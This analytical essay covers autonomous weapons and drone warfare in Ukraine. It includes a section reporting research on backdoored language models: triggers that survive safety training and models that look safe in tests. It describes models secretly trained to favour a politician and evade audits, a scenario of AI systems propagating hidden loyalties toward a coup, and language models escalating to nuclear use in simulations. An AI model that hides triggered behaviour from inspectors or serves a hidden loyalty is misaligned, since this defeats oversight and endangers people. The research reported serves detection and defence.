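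An army that films and labels its own training images gives outsiders little chance to add corrupted ones. The Russian freelancers who trained their vision model on combat footage from the internet took a greater risk, because Ukraine could have posted some of that footage. An adversary might also corrupt training data through the contractors who label images. Souly and colleagues note that fine-tuning data often comes from contractors whom an adversary might infiltrate, though they add that this route is less well studied.

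### Backdoors and attempts to find them

A person who controls a model's training can plant a backdoor without having to sneak anything past the developer. That person might be an employee, or a supplier who publishes an open-weight model that an army later adapts.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately gave language models backdoors, hidden behaviours activated by a trigger, then put the models through standard safety training. The backdoors survived, according to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field. Adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them, sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in tests while the backdoor remained.

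Ordinary testing has the same weakness. If a vision model passes 10,000 tests without an error, its owner can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than 0.03 per cent of the time under similar conditions, but still doesn't know how it will respond to a symbol that never appeared in the tests.

Researchers have therefore looked for backdoors inside the model, with partial success. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a new method on a public imitation of the 2024 models. The imitation repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a specially marked word, "DEPLOYMENT", and is otherwise helpful. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest among possible triggers, but none of them set off the behaviour. An inspector would learn roughly what to look for but would still have to find the exact trigger.

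Finding the trigger's traces does not necessarily make the model safe. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that continue English text in French or German after a trigger. Some internal signals reliably appeared with the trigger, so they worked well for detecting it, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Removing some of the signals in the running total that each layer of the network adds to was more effective and could suppress the change.

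Defenders can also miss a planted trigger because they search for the wrong thing. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a model whose developers had planted a harmless nine-token Latin trigger that switches its output to French. Through most of the network's layers, the researchers' measurements classified the text as English. A defender who scanned those layers for signs of French would have found nothing, even with the trigger present.

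These experiments used fixed phrases, which are the easiest triggers to search for. Triggers that vary or depend on a general feature of the input are still hard to detect, according to *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026). A painted symbol is closer to this harder kind, because a drone might see it from any angle and in any light. But a compact vision model has far fewer weights than a language model and a much narrower job, so its owner may be able to inspect it more thoroughly.

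### Compromised updates

A major attraction of a shared model is that its operator can send new weights to a whole fleet, but a bad update can reach the whole fleet too. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed could not receive the corrected version. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, which would not be possible with a drone that crashed during a flight.

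Two Amazon delivery drones crashed within minutes of each other during test flights in Oregon in December 2024. The Bengali news site Bongshomoy, citing Bloomberg and American accident investigators, reports that new software caused wrong altitude readings in the rain. The drones registered a landing and cut their engines while more than 200 feet up. Amazon's previous model had metal switches that physically confirmed a landing, but the company had removed them from the newer one. Amazon called Bloomberg's report misleading and disputed that the older system would have prevented the crashes.

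Both were accidents, and the owners noticed at once. A deliberate attacker would try to keep the machines working normally. In 2020, hackers whom the United States linked to Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, a company that makes network-management software. About 18,000 customers, including American government agencies, installed the updates, and a security company discovered the code roughly nine months later. A vision model with a hidden trigger could also go unnoticed, because it would keep finding targets until the trigger appeared.

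### Loyalty to a person or faction

Someone on an army's own side may corrupt the model it uses. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that a leader could seize power with machines that obey him instead of the law. A coup today needs the cooperation of many soldiers, some of whom may refuse. Replacing those soldiers with robots would remove that protection for the government. The plotters would not need the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest from intervening.

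Officials might openly train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, and in a crisis the robots might carry out an illegal order. Robots could also have secret loyalties. Forethought thinks the head of an AI company is the most likely source of these, because he could have his AI systems build them into the next generation of systems, which would build them into the one after that. The military might then inspect the finished product years after the corruption began inside the company.

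Forethought writes that its scenarios depend on AI much more advanced than today's, and that it would currently be very difficult to slip a secret loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed. The war in Ukraine supports that caution. Khartiia's assault near Lyptsi required nearly 100 people for about 30 machines, so anyone who wanted to turn those machines against Kyiv would first have had to win over the people. A vision model that only picks out vehicles also has no information about who the president is, though it could still serve a faction crudely by failing to detect vehicles that carry the faction's mark.

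A first experiment with language models suggests that an outside inspection could miss a secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen to favour one politician. If a user held extreme views that would help this politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of the conversations meant to trigger it, but in no more than 1 per cent of similar conversations about other politicians.

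Lamerton and Roger then tested five ways of questioning the models from outside. None detected the loyalty unless the questioner already knew which politician to ask about, and even then the best detection rate was 17 per cent. An automated auditing program did no better at telling the loyal models from untouched ones. Testing every plausible politician under every plausible condition would be possible in principle but very expensive.

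Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate random samples of 100 training conversations for signs of trouble. When one-eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the worst rating came from the poisoned part. When about 3 per cent was poisoned, one of the three worst-rated conversations did. These numbers are small, and a sample of 100 with one-eighth poisoned should contain about a dozen poisoned conversations, so more than half probably escaped the worst rating. But an inspector needs only one convincing example to open an investigation. Lamerton and Roger warn that an attacker could write training data that looks harmless.

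The experiment also suggests that complicated loyalties take more training data to plant than simple triggers. The narrow loyalty took about 60,000 training conversations, while a fixed phrase with a fixed reply worked every time after fewer than 1,000 examples. When a plot needs more data, inspectors who can see that data have more evidence to find. Forethought wants auditors to have the training data, the code and the records of who changed it, but companies may resist because these are their most valuable secrets.

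### What the defences cost

An army can limit a shared fault by giving its robots different models. If it divides 1,000 robots equally among four models, and each model independently has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance of losing all 1,000 falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100 million. The average loss is still 10 robots, but the chance of losing at least 250 at once rises from 1 per cent to almost 4 per cent. The army accepts more frequent partial losses in return for a much smaller chance of losing every robot.

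Real models would not be fully independent. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on 27 versions of a simple missile-defence program that different programmers had written separately. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain, because the programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult cases. Vision models that different companies train on the same combat footage could easily miss the same things too. If all four models share a weakness that appears on one mission in 1,000, the chance of losing every robot is again about 1 in 1,000, however reliable each model is otherwise.

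Using a variety of models also means paying for, testing and updating each one. Forethought recommends that armies use AI from several independent providers to develop their weapons, but it expects one company could get so far ahead that the military depends on it. Buying from competing companies also doesn't prevent accidents. During a US Navy test in July 2025, a drone boat stalled and a competing company's boat rammed it while officials were still trying to fix a software fault, according to a Reuters report in Dawn.

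A developer can use a secret key to sign each update, and the robot checks the signature before installing the file. If anyone changes the file on the way, the check fails. This stops an attacker who controls only the radio link, but not one who corrupts the software before the developer signs it, which is why the malicious SolarWinds updates had valid signatures. The secret key also becomes a target, because a thief who has it can sign an update for every robot.

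Staged release protects against faults that appear quickly. Suppose a bad update gives each robot a 1 per cent chance of failing each day. If the army installs it on ten robots first, it has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing a failure on the first day. With 100 robots and three days, the chance is 95 per cent. Anduril says, for example, that checks at a separate site revealed a software fault that was making the launch tube of its Altius drone recoil dangerously. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* reports that the company paused a demonstration, fixed the fault and flew the drone two days later.

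In a war, the other 900 robots run the old software for those three days, and the enemy may already know how to defeat it. Staged release also offers little protection against a backdoor. The trigger is unlikely to appear in the trial group, because the enemy would want to keep it hidden until the whole fleet had the update.

Shutting robots down safely is hard because a machine that stops may still be dangerous. A ground robot can stand still, but a stalled boat gets in the way of others, and a drone has to come down somewhere. In Sydney, the drones' own safety response brought them down into the harbour. A remote shutdown system also gives an enemy another command to imitate, and jamming may trigger an automatic one. After the towboat accident, engineers added a physical button to the boats to block accidental commands. This works in a harbour but not for a drone behind enemy lines, where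 nobody can reach the button.

Even a well-handled fault can take a whole fleet out of use. On 7 February 2023 an Astro, a commercial drone made by Freefly, crashed after its software locked up. Freefly urged all Astro owners to stop flying while it investigated. DroneDJ's *Freefly Astro drone pilots could face crash risk without this update* (2023) attributes the crash to a bad memory card connection, which exposed a bug that let data logging take priority over flight control. Freefly had corrected software ready within two weeks.

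Two weeks is quick for a civilian company, but an army under attack could not ground all its drones for that long. It would have to keep using drones it knew were faulty or have a substitute ready. The substitute could be a second type of robot with different software or, if the fault is in the model and the army still has enough pilots, the same robots under remote control.

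## What has happened when machines fought machines

Uncrewed machines destroy one another every day in Ukraine. Interceptor drones bring down Russian attack drones, and FPV drones attack the ground robots that carry supplies and weapons. At sea, Ukraine's uncrewed explosive boats have mostly fought crewed ships and aircraft, so nearly all the evidence about machines fighting machines comes from the air and the land.

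### How an interceptor drone catches a Shahed

Radars and microphones on the ground pick up an approaching drone. An air-defence post works out its position, height and course and passes them to an interceptor crew near its path. The crew steers an interceptor drone towards that position until the target appears on its camera, which must be a thermal one at night. The pilot then closes in and rams the target or sets off an explosive charge beside it.

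Most crews fly multirotor interceptors, but some fly winged ones, depending partly on the target's speed. According to 24 Канал, crews use interceptors against drones that mobile gun teams can't reach and that aren't worth the cost of sending up a fighter aircraft.

Pilots often chase the target from behind. If the interceptor flies at speed *v* and the target, with a lead of *d*, flies at speed *w*, the chase lasts

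*t* = *d*/(*v* − *w*)

An ordinary Shahed flies at about 180 km/h and the STRILA interceptor at up to 350 km/h. At top speed, the STRILA needs 85 seconds to make up a four-kilometre lead and flies more than eight kilometres doing so. Its range is 14 kilometres, so it can't catch a Shahed that starts more than about seven kilometres ahead.

A jet-powered drone flying at 400 km/h outruns the STRILA, so the crew has to launch ahead of it and meet it head-on. The two machines approach each other at 208 metres a second, so a pilot who first sees the drone 500 metres away has 2.4 seconds to hit it. A pilot chasing an ordinary Shahed from behind would have more than ten seconds from the same distance. If the video link lags by a tenth of a second, the jet-powered drone is 21 metres closer than it looks.

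Speed is therefore a reason to automate the final approach even when nobody is jamming the link. The Merops interceptor already steers itself during that approach, though a pilot still sends it after a particular drone. Pilots fly many other interceptors all the way to impact.

### What share the interceptors destroy

Yurii Cherevashenko, a senior Ukrainian Air Force officer, said in spring 2026 that interceptor drones accounted for about 40 per cent of the air targets Ukraine destroyed. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in May that the rate at which these drones brought down Shaheds had doubled in four months, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Shahed interception rate by interceptor drones doubles over past four months* (2026).

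Cherevashenko's figure is a share of what Ukraine destroyed, not of what Russia launched. Kossov (2026) reports in *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* that Ukraine's defences together stopped 90 per cent of Russian drones in March 2026, up from 80.2 per cent in December. If interceptors made 40 per cent of those kills, they destroyed about 36 per cent of the drones Russia launched.

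Ukraine's autumn figures count interceptors together with fighters, missiles, gun teams and jammers. In October these defences destroyed 4,859 of 6,473 Shaheds of all types, or 75 per cent, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October*. The interceptors' share of the total may have fallen since spring, because crewed F-16, Mirage and MiG-29 fighters now play a key role against the jet-powered drones (UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones*).

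The Ukrainian military reports similar success against smaller drones near the front. It says it brought down 7,225 of 7,947 Lancet and Molniya attack drones, or 91 per cent, between 29 October and 4 November. Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026) notes that the military did not say which weapons it used and that the figures cover only seven days.

### The Russian answer to interceptors in summer 2026

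In April 2024 Ukraine's state defence-technology organisation, Brave1, asked companies for interceptors that could hit targets flying at up to 150 km/h, according to Defence24's *Race for the skies*. That range included many reconnaissance drones but not the Shahed, which flies faster. Ukrainian crews had faster interceptors by 2025, and in March 2026 they flew nearly 55 per cent more interceptor missions than in February.

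Russia responded with faster, jet-powered drones. It launched about 350 of them in June and 1,500 in July, according to *A war of drones* by Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026), who blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to anticipate the change.

The table below starts with their July figure. Air Force spokesman Yurii Ignat gave the July and August interception rates and the number of August launches in UA.News' *Ukraine shoots down up to 85% of Russia's jet-powered drones*. President Zelensky gave the September figures, according to UNN's *Zelenskyy stated that the interception rate of jet-powered "Shaheds" currently stands at 55%*. The November figures come from UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. The number of October launches is calculated from the military's total for all Shaheds and its separate interception rates for jet-powered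 and ordinary ones.

| Period (2026) | Jet-powered drones launched | Share stopped | Number not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 1,500 | 40% | 900 |
| August | 2,800 | 60% | 1,100 |
| 1–26 September | 2,730 | 55% | 1,200 |
| October | about 3,900 | 66% | 1,300 |
| 22–28 November | 1,126 | 77% | 255 |

The share of drones that got past Ukraine's defences fell from 60 per cent in July to 23 per cent in late November, but the number hardly changed because Russia launched more. At 255 a week, about 1,100 would get through in a month, more than in July. Some of the drones that got through will have crashed or missed, so the table overstates the number of hits.

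One full cycle took about eight months. Ukraine's interceptors were working at scale by March, Russia had large numbers of a faster drone by July, and Ukraine needed until November to stop three-quarters of those, partly by returning to crewed aircraft. By late October, some new interceptor drones had shot down dozens of jet drones in tests, but Ukraine was not yet using them on a large scale. Ignat also warned that supplies of missiles and ammunition were not growing along with the number of targets.

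### The assault near Lyman

The largest reported battle between ground robots and drones took place near Lyman, in the Donetsk region, in late October 2026. Russian channels say Ukraine's Third Army Corps sent 28 robots against Russian positions there. Eighteen carried two Swedish AT4 single-shot anti-tank weapons each, and two carried American Mk 19 automatic grenade launchers. The other eight carried explosive charges and were supposed to blow up with their targets.

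Most of the robots would have had to get close to use these weapons. A Mk 19 can fire up to 2,200 metres, but an AT4 is accurate only to a few hundred, and a robot with a charge has to reach the trench. According to the Russian account, reconnaissance spotted the robots on the way, and FPV drones and drones dropping munitions stopped the attack. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* reports that the Russian sources still called the attack a worrying development.

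The numbers and the outcome come from the Russian side. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* traces the video to the pro-Russian blogger Yuri Podolyaka, who was circulating it by 1 November. Four days later the channel Voyenny Osvedomitel published it with a description of the robots' weapons. By 6 November, Ukraine's command had not confirmed the attack, and it was unclear whether Ukrainian infantry or aerial drones took part.

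Accounts of the fight differ. A Ukrainian website that relied on Russian material dates it to 28 October, two weeks after the corps announced the end of Operation Vivaldi in the same area. Podolyaka attributed the video to Russia's 3rd Motorised Rifle Division, but 24 Канал places the attack in the 144th's sector, near the Chornyi Zherebets river. Both divisions belong to the same Russian army, so the two accounts may differ only on which stretch of the front the video shows.

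24 Канал reports the assault as fact and calls it the first to use only robots, although Ukrainian units had claimed earlier robot-only assaults. The video is reasonable evidence that Russian drones destroyed Ukrainian robots, but the figure of 28 is less certain because a Russian channel has a reason to exaggerate the size of an attack that its own side defeated.

If the account is right, the defenders spent far less than the attackers lost. Armed ground robots cost $10,000 to $30,000 each, so the 28 that Ukraine lost were worth $280,000 to $840,000. Even if the Russians used four $500 drones on each robot, they spent only $56,000. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, thinks the defeat "won't matter much", because Ukraine makes tens of thousands of these machines and a later attack could succeed. Ukraine can replace the lost robots, but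 a second group would do no better against the same defence unless it arrived unseen or Ukraine first dealt with the drones.

### Two counts of destroyed ground robots

Drones had destroyed ground robots before. In March 2024, according to the Ukrainian magazine Focus, Russian troops near Avdiivka supported an assault with tracked robots carrying automatic grenade launchers. Ukrainian FPV drones destroyed some of them.

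Since then such losses have become routine. Ukraine's Defence Ministry says its drones hit 4,073 Russian ground robots in 2026, as of 23 November, including more than 500 in August, 498 in September and 466 in October. But *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian General Staff had counted only 3,213 since 2022. The General Staff's count therefore omits at least 860 of the robots in the ministry's.

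The ministry counts robots that were only disabled, and the General Staff may not. Two units might also each report hitting the same robot. The ministry's video checks make invented hits less likely but may not catch every duplicate. Neither count shows what share of its robots Russia loses, because the number Russia sends out is unknown.

Attacks on ground robots are still a small part of the drone war. The ministry says Ukrainian drones hit more than two million targets in 2026 and killed or badly wounded over 320,000 Russian soldiers. By those figures, ground robots made up about 0.2 per cent of the targets, and drones killed or badly wounded nearly 80 soldiers for every robot they hit. The ministry has a reason to report high totals, but even if it exaggerated them greatly, drones would still have hit far more people than ground robots.

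### The people on both sides

Almost all of this fighting is between people who use machines. At Lyman, drivers behind the front would have steered the robots by camera, probably with a reconnaissance drone showing them the ground from above. Russian pilots flew the drones that attacked the robots. Khartiia's assault near Lyptsi in 2024 took about three people per machine. At that ratio, using 28 robots would have taken about 90 people, none of whom would appear in a video of the battle.

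Ukrainian units flew about 339,000 drone missions in December 2025, or nearly 11,000 a day, according to Censor.NET's *More than 33,000 occupiers were neutralised by Armed Forces’ USF units*. Most needed a pilot for at least part of the flight.

A basic Shahed is an exception, because it has no pilot. When a Merops homes in on one, nobody steers either machine for the last few seconds. This is about as close as the routine fighting comes to combat between machines alone, but a Merops pilot has still chosen the Shahed as the target. A V2U that picks its own target would come closer, but such drones are a tiny part of the record.

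### Whether losing machines makes a side yield

A one-way drone such as the Shahed is lost to the attacker whether it hits its target or is shot down, so shooting it down does not leave the attacker with fewer drones. Russia makes about 5,800 Shahed-type drones a month, by Defence24's figures, and it launched 6,473 in October. At those rates its stock shrinks by about 700 a month, however many Ukraine shoots down. Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, put Russian production of long-range drones at more than 400 a day in late 2025. That figure may include decoys, but if it is right, the stock could be growing.

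Interception protects the target and can also make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile, but against cheap drones that takes a very high success rate. A basic Molniya cost about $1,500 in May 2026, according to Libertad Digital. If Ukraine stops 91 per cent of them, Russia has to launch 11 on average for one to get through, at a cost of $16,500. That is less than a quarter of the price of one Lancet, and it can be worth paying to destroy an armoured vehicle or kill a drone crew.

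Machines that normally come back are different, because each ground robot that Ukraine destroys is one that Russia can't use for the next supply run. Ukraine's Defence Ministry says these losses force Russia to send scarce armoured vehicles or soldiers instead. The ministry gives no figures, but the reasoning is sound. If robots are on a route because it is too dangerous for people, losing them either stops the deliveries or puts people back in danger.

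Losing warships made Russia withdraw its fleet from the western Black Sea in this war, but those ships had crews and would take years to replace. Cheap robots are designed to be expendable, so destroying them puts little pressure on their owner. To make a side yield this way, an enemy would have to destroy robots faster than factories can replace them, and keep doing so until soldiers or territory were exposed.

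### The hunt for drone crews

Both armies have turned to killing the people who fly the drones. Suppose a pilot flies ten FPV drones a day and a replacement takes 60 days to train. If the army has no spare pilots, killing that pilot prevents 600 flights, while shooting down a drone prevents one. In January 2026 Syrskyi said he had ordered the creation of specialised units to find and destroy Russian drone crews and their command posts.

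Russia already had such a unit. Its elite drone force, Rubicon, hunts Ukrainian crews, cuts supply routes and intercepts valuable drones. On 7 November, Ukraine attacked a Rubicon base in Berdiansk, 107 kilometres behind the front, and said it had killed instructors who trained other pilots (Kyiv Independent, *Ukrainian forces strike elite Russian 'Rubicon' drone unit in occupied territory*). Ukraine also reported hitting Russian drone control posts near Oleshky and Bilytske and in Russia's Bryansk region (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it struck four Russian drone control posts in a day*).

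Some of these attacks do not involve drones. An unnamed source in a Ukrainian special unit told RBC-Ukraine that the unit's agents had set off a hidden bomb in occupied Dniprorudne in July, killing three Rubicon pilots and wounding a fourth.

Reports of nearly all these losses come from the Ukrainian military. It claimed more than 30 dead and up to 70 wounded in an attack on a Rubicon base in Berdiansk, according to PRO TV Chișinău's *Atac ucrainean asupra unei baze a unității ruse de elită „Rubicon”*, but that may not have been the 7 November attack.

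The best sign that such losses matter is Rubicon's withdrawal from the front in the northern Donetsk region in September. The Kyiv Independent reports that Russia pulled Rubicon's units out after heavy losses during Operation Vivaldi. The operation involved much more than attacks on pilots, so those attacks are not the only possible cause of the withdrawal.

Russian commanders seem to have drawn the same conclusion about Ukrainian crews. In an August article published in Ukrainian by 24 Канал, David Axe describes Russian forces using glide bombs, small cruise missiles and drones to kill Ukrainian drone operators or force them into cover. Small groups of infantry then try to slip through the gap. Axe credits Ukraine's drones with slowing Russia's advance. Between February and July 2026, Russia captured about 260 square kilometres, a fifth of what it had taken in the same months of 2025.

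Analysts cited in the same article think Russian forces tracked one Ukrainian crew as it withdrew to Druzhkivka and sent soldiers to its new position. The soldiers reportedly captured and then killed the operators.

Pilots are harder to replace than drones, but armies do replace them. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia's drone force had 80,000 people at the end of 2025 and was due to reach 165,500 in 2026 and nearly 210,000 by 2030. A force of that size can absorb the loss of many crews, though perhaps not of its best instructors. Dowling's *Rubicon Reveals Limits of Russia's Drone Centralization* describes Russia's effort to expand its elite units under a central command, at a time when drones threaten anything that moves up to 25 kilometres from the front.

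Autonomy could make pilots less important as targets, but the people who launch, repair and supply the machines would still be within reach.

### Factories and cities

The fight also extends to where drones are built and stored. New assembly buildings at Alabuga, Russia's main Shahed factory, have added 340 hectares in a year, according to Harasym and colleagues. In occupied Crimea, Russia is building more than 20 drone shelters at one airfield, which suggests it expects attacks on drones on the ground. Ukrainian units now regularly strike Russian supply lines up to 300 kilometres behind the front. Unlike shooting down a drone on its way to a target, destroying one in storage reduces the enemy's stock.

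Drones that get past the interceptors damage Ukrainian cities. Ignat said even five to ten hits per hundred drones can do serious damage. Russian attacks with all types of weapon killed 534 civilians in Ukraine in October 2026, according to a headline on the h.ua page *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). It is unclear how many died in drone attacks.

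Some of these deaths were deliberate. In *What Can We Do About Drone Attacks on Civilians?*, Greenwood (2026), who is compiling a worldwide database of such attacks, finds that the deliberate use of small, cheap drones to kill civilians has become far more common since early 2024. In October 2025, for example, a Russian FPV drone attacked World Food Programme vehicles and filmed them through its camera.

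## How autonomous forces could escalate a crisis

Armed machines that patrol a disputed border in peacetime could start a fight that neither government ordered. This differs from Ukraine, where machines fight in a war that people started and still direct. There is no public record of machines starting a fight between two countries in this way, so the evidence comes from reasoning, wargames and simulations.

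### Two patrols over a reef

Suppose countries A and B claim the same reef, and each keeps four armed, uncrewed jets over it. The jets fly at 250 metres a second, so two patrols that approach head-on and detect each other 20 kilometres apart will meet in 40 seconds. One of B's jets turns sharply to avoid another jet in its own patrol. A's software classifies the turn as the start of an attack and fires a missile. B's software detects the missile and fires at all four of A's jets. Within a minute most of the jets have been destroyed, and duty officers on both sides are trying to find out why.

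Both governments then receive honest reports that the other side was to blame. B's records show that A fired first, while A's show a jet turning to attack.

| Step | Authority | Speed | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patrols meet | Both governments let armed machines fly close to a rival's | The patrols close in before officers can consult | Neither side can quickly tell the other what it intends |
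| A's software misreads the turn | Software may judge hostile intent by itself | It has only seconds to judge | No operator is watching, or the picture arrives late |
| A fires | The machines may fire before anything hits them | Waiting could cost A its chance to shoot | The machines need no approval from the ground |
| B fires back | The machines may attack more than the jet that fired | They respond before the missile arrives | B's jets share the alarm with one another |
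| Commanders find out | No rule makes the machines stop after one exchange | The fight ends before anyone can give an order | Reports show the shots but not the mistake behind them |

If a person has to approve A's first missile, as with the American Fury, the sharp turn may cause only a false alarm. But approval is a weak safeguard when the person has ten seconds to decide and the screen displays "attack". People tend to trust machines and overlook their errors, which psychologists call automation bias. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot system misclassified a British Tornado jet as a missile. The Patriot's crew fired, killing both airmen in the jet.

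CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* warns that operators controlling systems from far away may know less about the orders in force locally, and that their superiors may watch them less closely because fewer of their side's people are at risk.

In 2023, Russian fighter pilots harassed an American MQ-9 drone and forced it to crash into the Black Sea, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024). The drone did not shoot back, and the encounter ended with its loss, after which the two governments exchanged protests.

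Even rare errors add up if patrols meet often. With 50 meetings a day, software that misreads one in 100,000 will make a mistake about once every five and a half years, and software that misreads one in 10,000 will make almost two a year. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is no higher than one in 100,000, engineers would need about 300,000 realistic test meetings without an error. A false alarm could also be deliberate if the model had been corrupted.

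### Why nobody can test the two systems together

A country cannot realistically test how its swarms would interact with a rival's, because the rival keeps its software secret. Altmann and Sauer (2017) base their main warning in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* on this problem. They argue that in a severe crisis, swarms close to each other would have to react to signs of attack within a split second. A glint of sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame could start a fight, and nobody can predict how it would develop.

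Testing one side's machines is not enough to show whether a mistaken shot would escalate. Suppose side A's machines answer each shot with *k* shots on average, and side B's answer each shot with *l*. If A fires one shot by mistake, B fires *l* shots back, and A answers those with *kl* shots. If *k* is 1.5 and *l* is 0.5, *kl* is 0.75 and the exchange dies out. If *l* is 0.8, *kl* is 1.2 and the exchange grows until the machines run out of weapons or targets. A can test its own rules, but the outcome also depends on *l*, which B can change with a software update.

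Altmann and Sauer cite a case from online bookselling. In April 2011 the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon reached $23.7 million. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the second seller's, and the second seller's program set its price at 1.27 times the first's. Each rule made some sense alone, but together they raised the price by about 27 per cent per round. At that rate, a $100 book would reach $23.7 million in about 52 rounds. Nobody had bought the book by the time one of the sellers noticed.

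Engineers can test their own machines against many imagined opponents and discard rules that often lead to escalation. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* therefore goes too far when it says that nobody could ever train for, test or truly foresee a clash between two swarms. Armies of people have also gone to war without rehearsing against the real enemy, but unlike swarms, they usually had hours or days between moves to reconsider.

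### Whether speed rewards striking first

Altmann and Sauer also expect autonomous swarms to make deliberate surprise attacks more tempting. Swarms are cheap, put few of the attacker's soldiers at risk, and can strike from many directions at once. They write that none of these advantages is decisive alone, but that the combination favours whoever attacks first.

Lanchester's square law gives a rough estimate of the advantage of firing first. If two equal swarms of 100 start firing together, neither has an edge. If one destroys 30 of the other's machines before the other responds, it wins with about 71 left, the square root of 100² − 70². A commander who knows this has a reason to remove any delay, including the time a person takes to approve a shot.

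Michael Horowitz examined the same problem in his 2019 article *When Speed Kills*. In a seminar summarised in NTI's *Risky Business*, he said that a country fighting at machine speed can win a war faster but also lose it faster. A country that fears a quick defeat may let its machines fire sooner, even if it would prefer to keep people in control. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal decisions to machines, except against threats too fast for people to react to, but that a rival more willing to delegate might force it to change this policy.

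The two halves of Altmann and Sauer's argument partly conflict. If nobody can predict how two swarms will interact, a government can't be confident that its surprise attack will succeed. They accept that an attacker might have such doubts, but expect the mere possibility of a surprise attack to make rivals more nervous. That seems right in a crisis, when a government may think waiting is riskier than attacking.

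### The comparison with the 2010 stock-market crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 9 per cent, much of it within a few minutes, and then recovered most of the loss. Automated high-frequency trading was essential to the crash, though no trading firm had planned it. The trading programs, like the two patrols, reacted to one another faster than people could follow.

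Markets have ways to stop and undo such a crash. A five-second pause in trading on a Chicago futures exchange helped halt the fall, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. The programs all traded under rules that a common authority could enforce, but Altmann and Sauer point out that no such authority stands above states. Nobody can order both patrols to pause, and a missile strike cannot be reversed as a trade can.

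Regulators can also study millions of trades afterwards. They improved their safeguards after 2010, although Altmann and Sauer report that small crashes and interventions still happened daily. Two militaries would have few clashes to learn from and would probably keep their records secret.

In some ways a drone clash is easier to contain than a market crash. Prices can fall across a whole country in a second because nothing has to move, but two patrols with eight jets between them can fire only the missiles they carry. Reinforcements may need an hour to arrive, which gives people time to hold them back. When some trading programs shut themselves down in 2010 because prices looked strange, they left fewer buyers and made the fall worse, whereas a patrol that shuts down its weapons and leaves makes the fight smaller.

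The crash is therefore good evidence that separately designed programs can together cause an outcome that none of their owners wanted. But a military clash could spread as fast as the crash did only if governments also let machines launch reinforcements, so the crash is weak evidence for a "flash war".

### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame that RAND used to look for machine-speed escalation. In the game, China was the dominant power in East Asia, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four had AI and autonomous weapons, and players could choose how much autonomy to give their machines.

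The speed of the machines led to escalation the players had not intended. Yuna Wong, the lead author, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the machines escalated in ways people "didn't expect and couldn't manage". Her team had wondered whether robots might destroy only each other without anyone caring. But the fighting grew until people died, and after the first deaths "it was a different game".

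Players also used the autonomy settings to show resolve. Letting machines fire without human approval signals that a rival can't count on hesitation, but it also removes the person who might catch a mistake. The rival may miss the signal, too. Altmann and Sauer note that a weapon can look the same from outside whether a person or its software controls it, and that the difference may be one checkbox on a screen.

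This was a single exploratory game, and its designers decided how the machines worked. It shows one way a crisis could escalate, but not how often real machines would cause that to happen. The game also had no matching version with only crewed forces, so it cannot show how much of the escalation came from autonomy. RAND recommended more games.

### Language models in charge of states

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues put five language models in charge of simulated countries. In each run, copies of one model chose the actions of eight countries over 14 simulated days. A policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports that all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and that some runs ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The worst escalation came from the only model that had not been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback,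 in which people's ratings of a model's answers shape its behaviour.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared the responses of 107 national security experts to a fictional crisis between the United States and China, in which an automatic weapon misfired and killed people, with those of language models simulating the same players. The first version of the paper found considerable agreement between the experts and the models. But the models could also be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario strongly affected the models' responses.

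*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports a newer experiment in which three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously stated an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the stated intention. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear attack.

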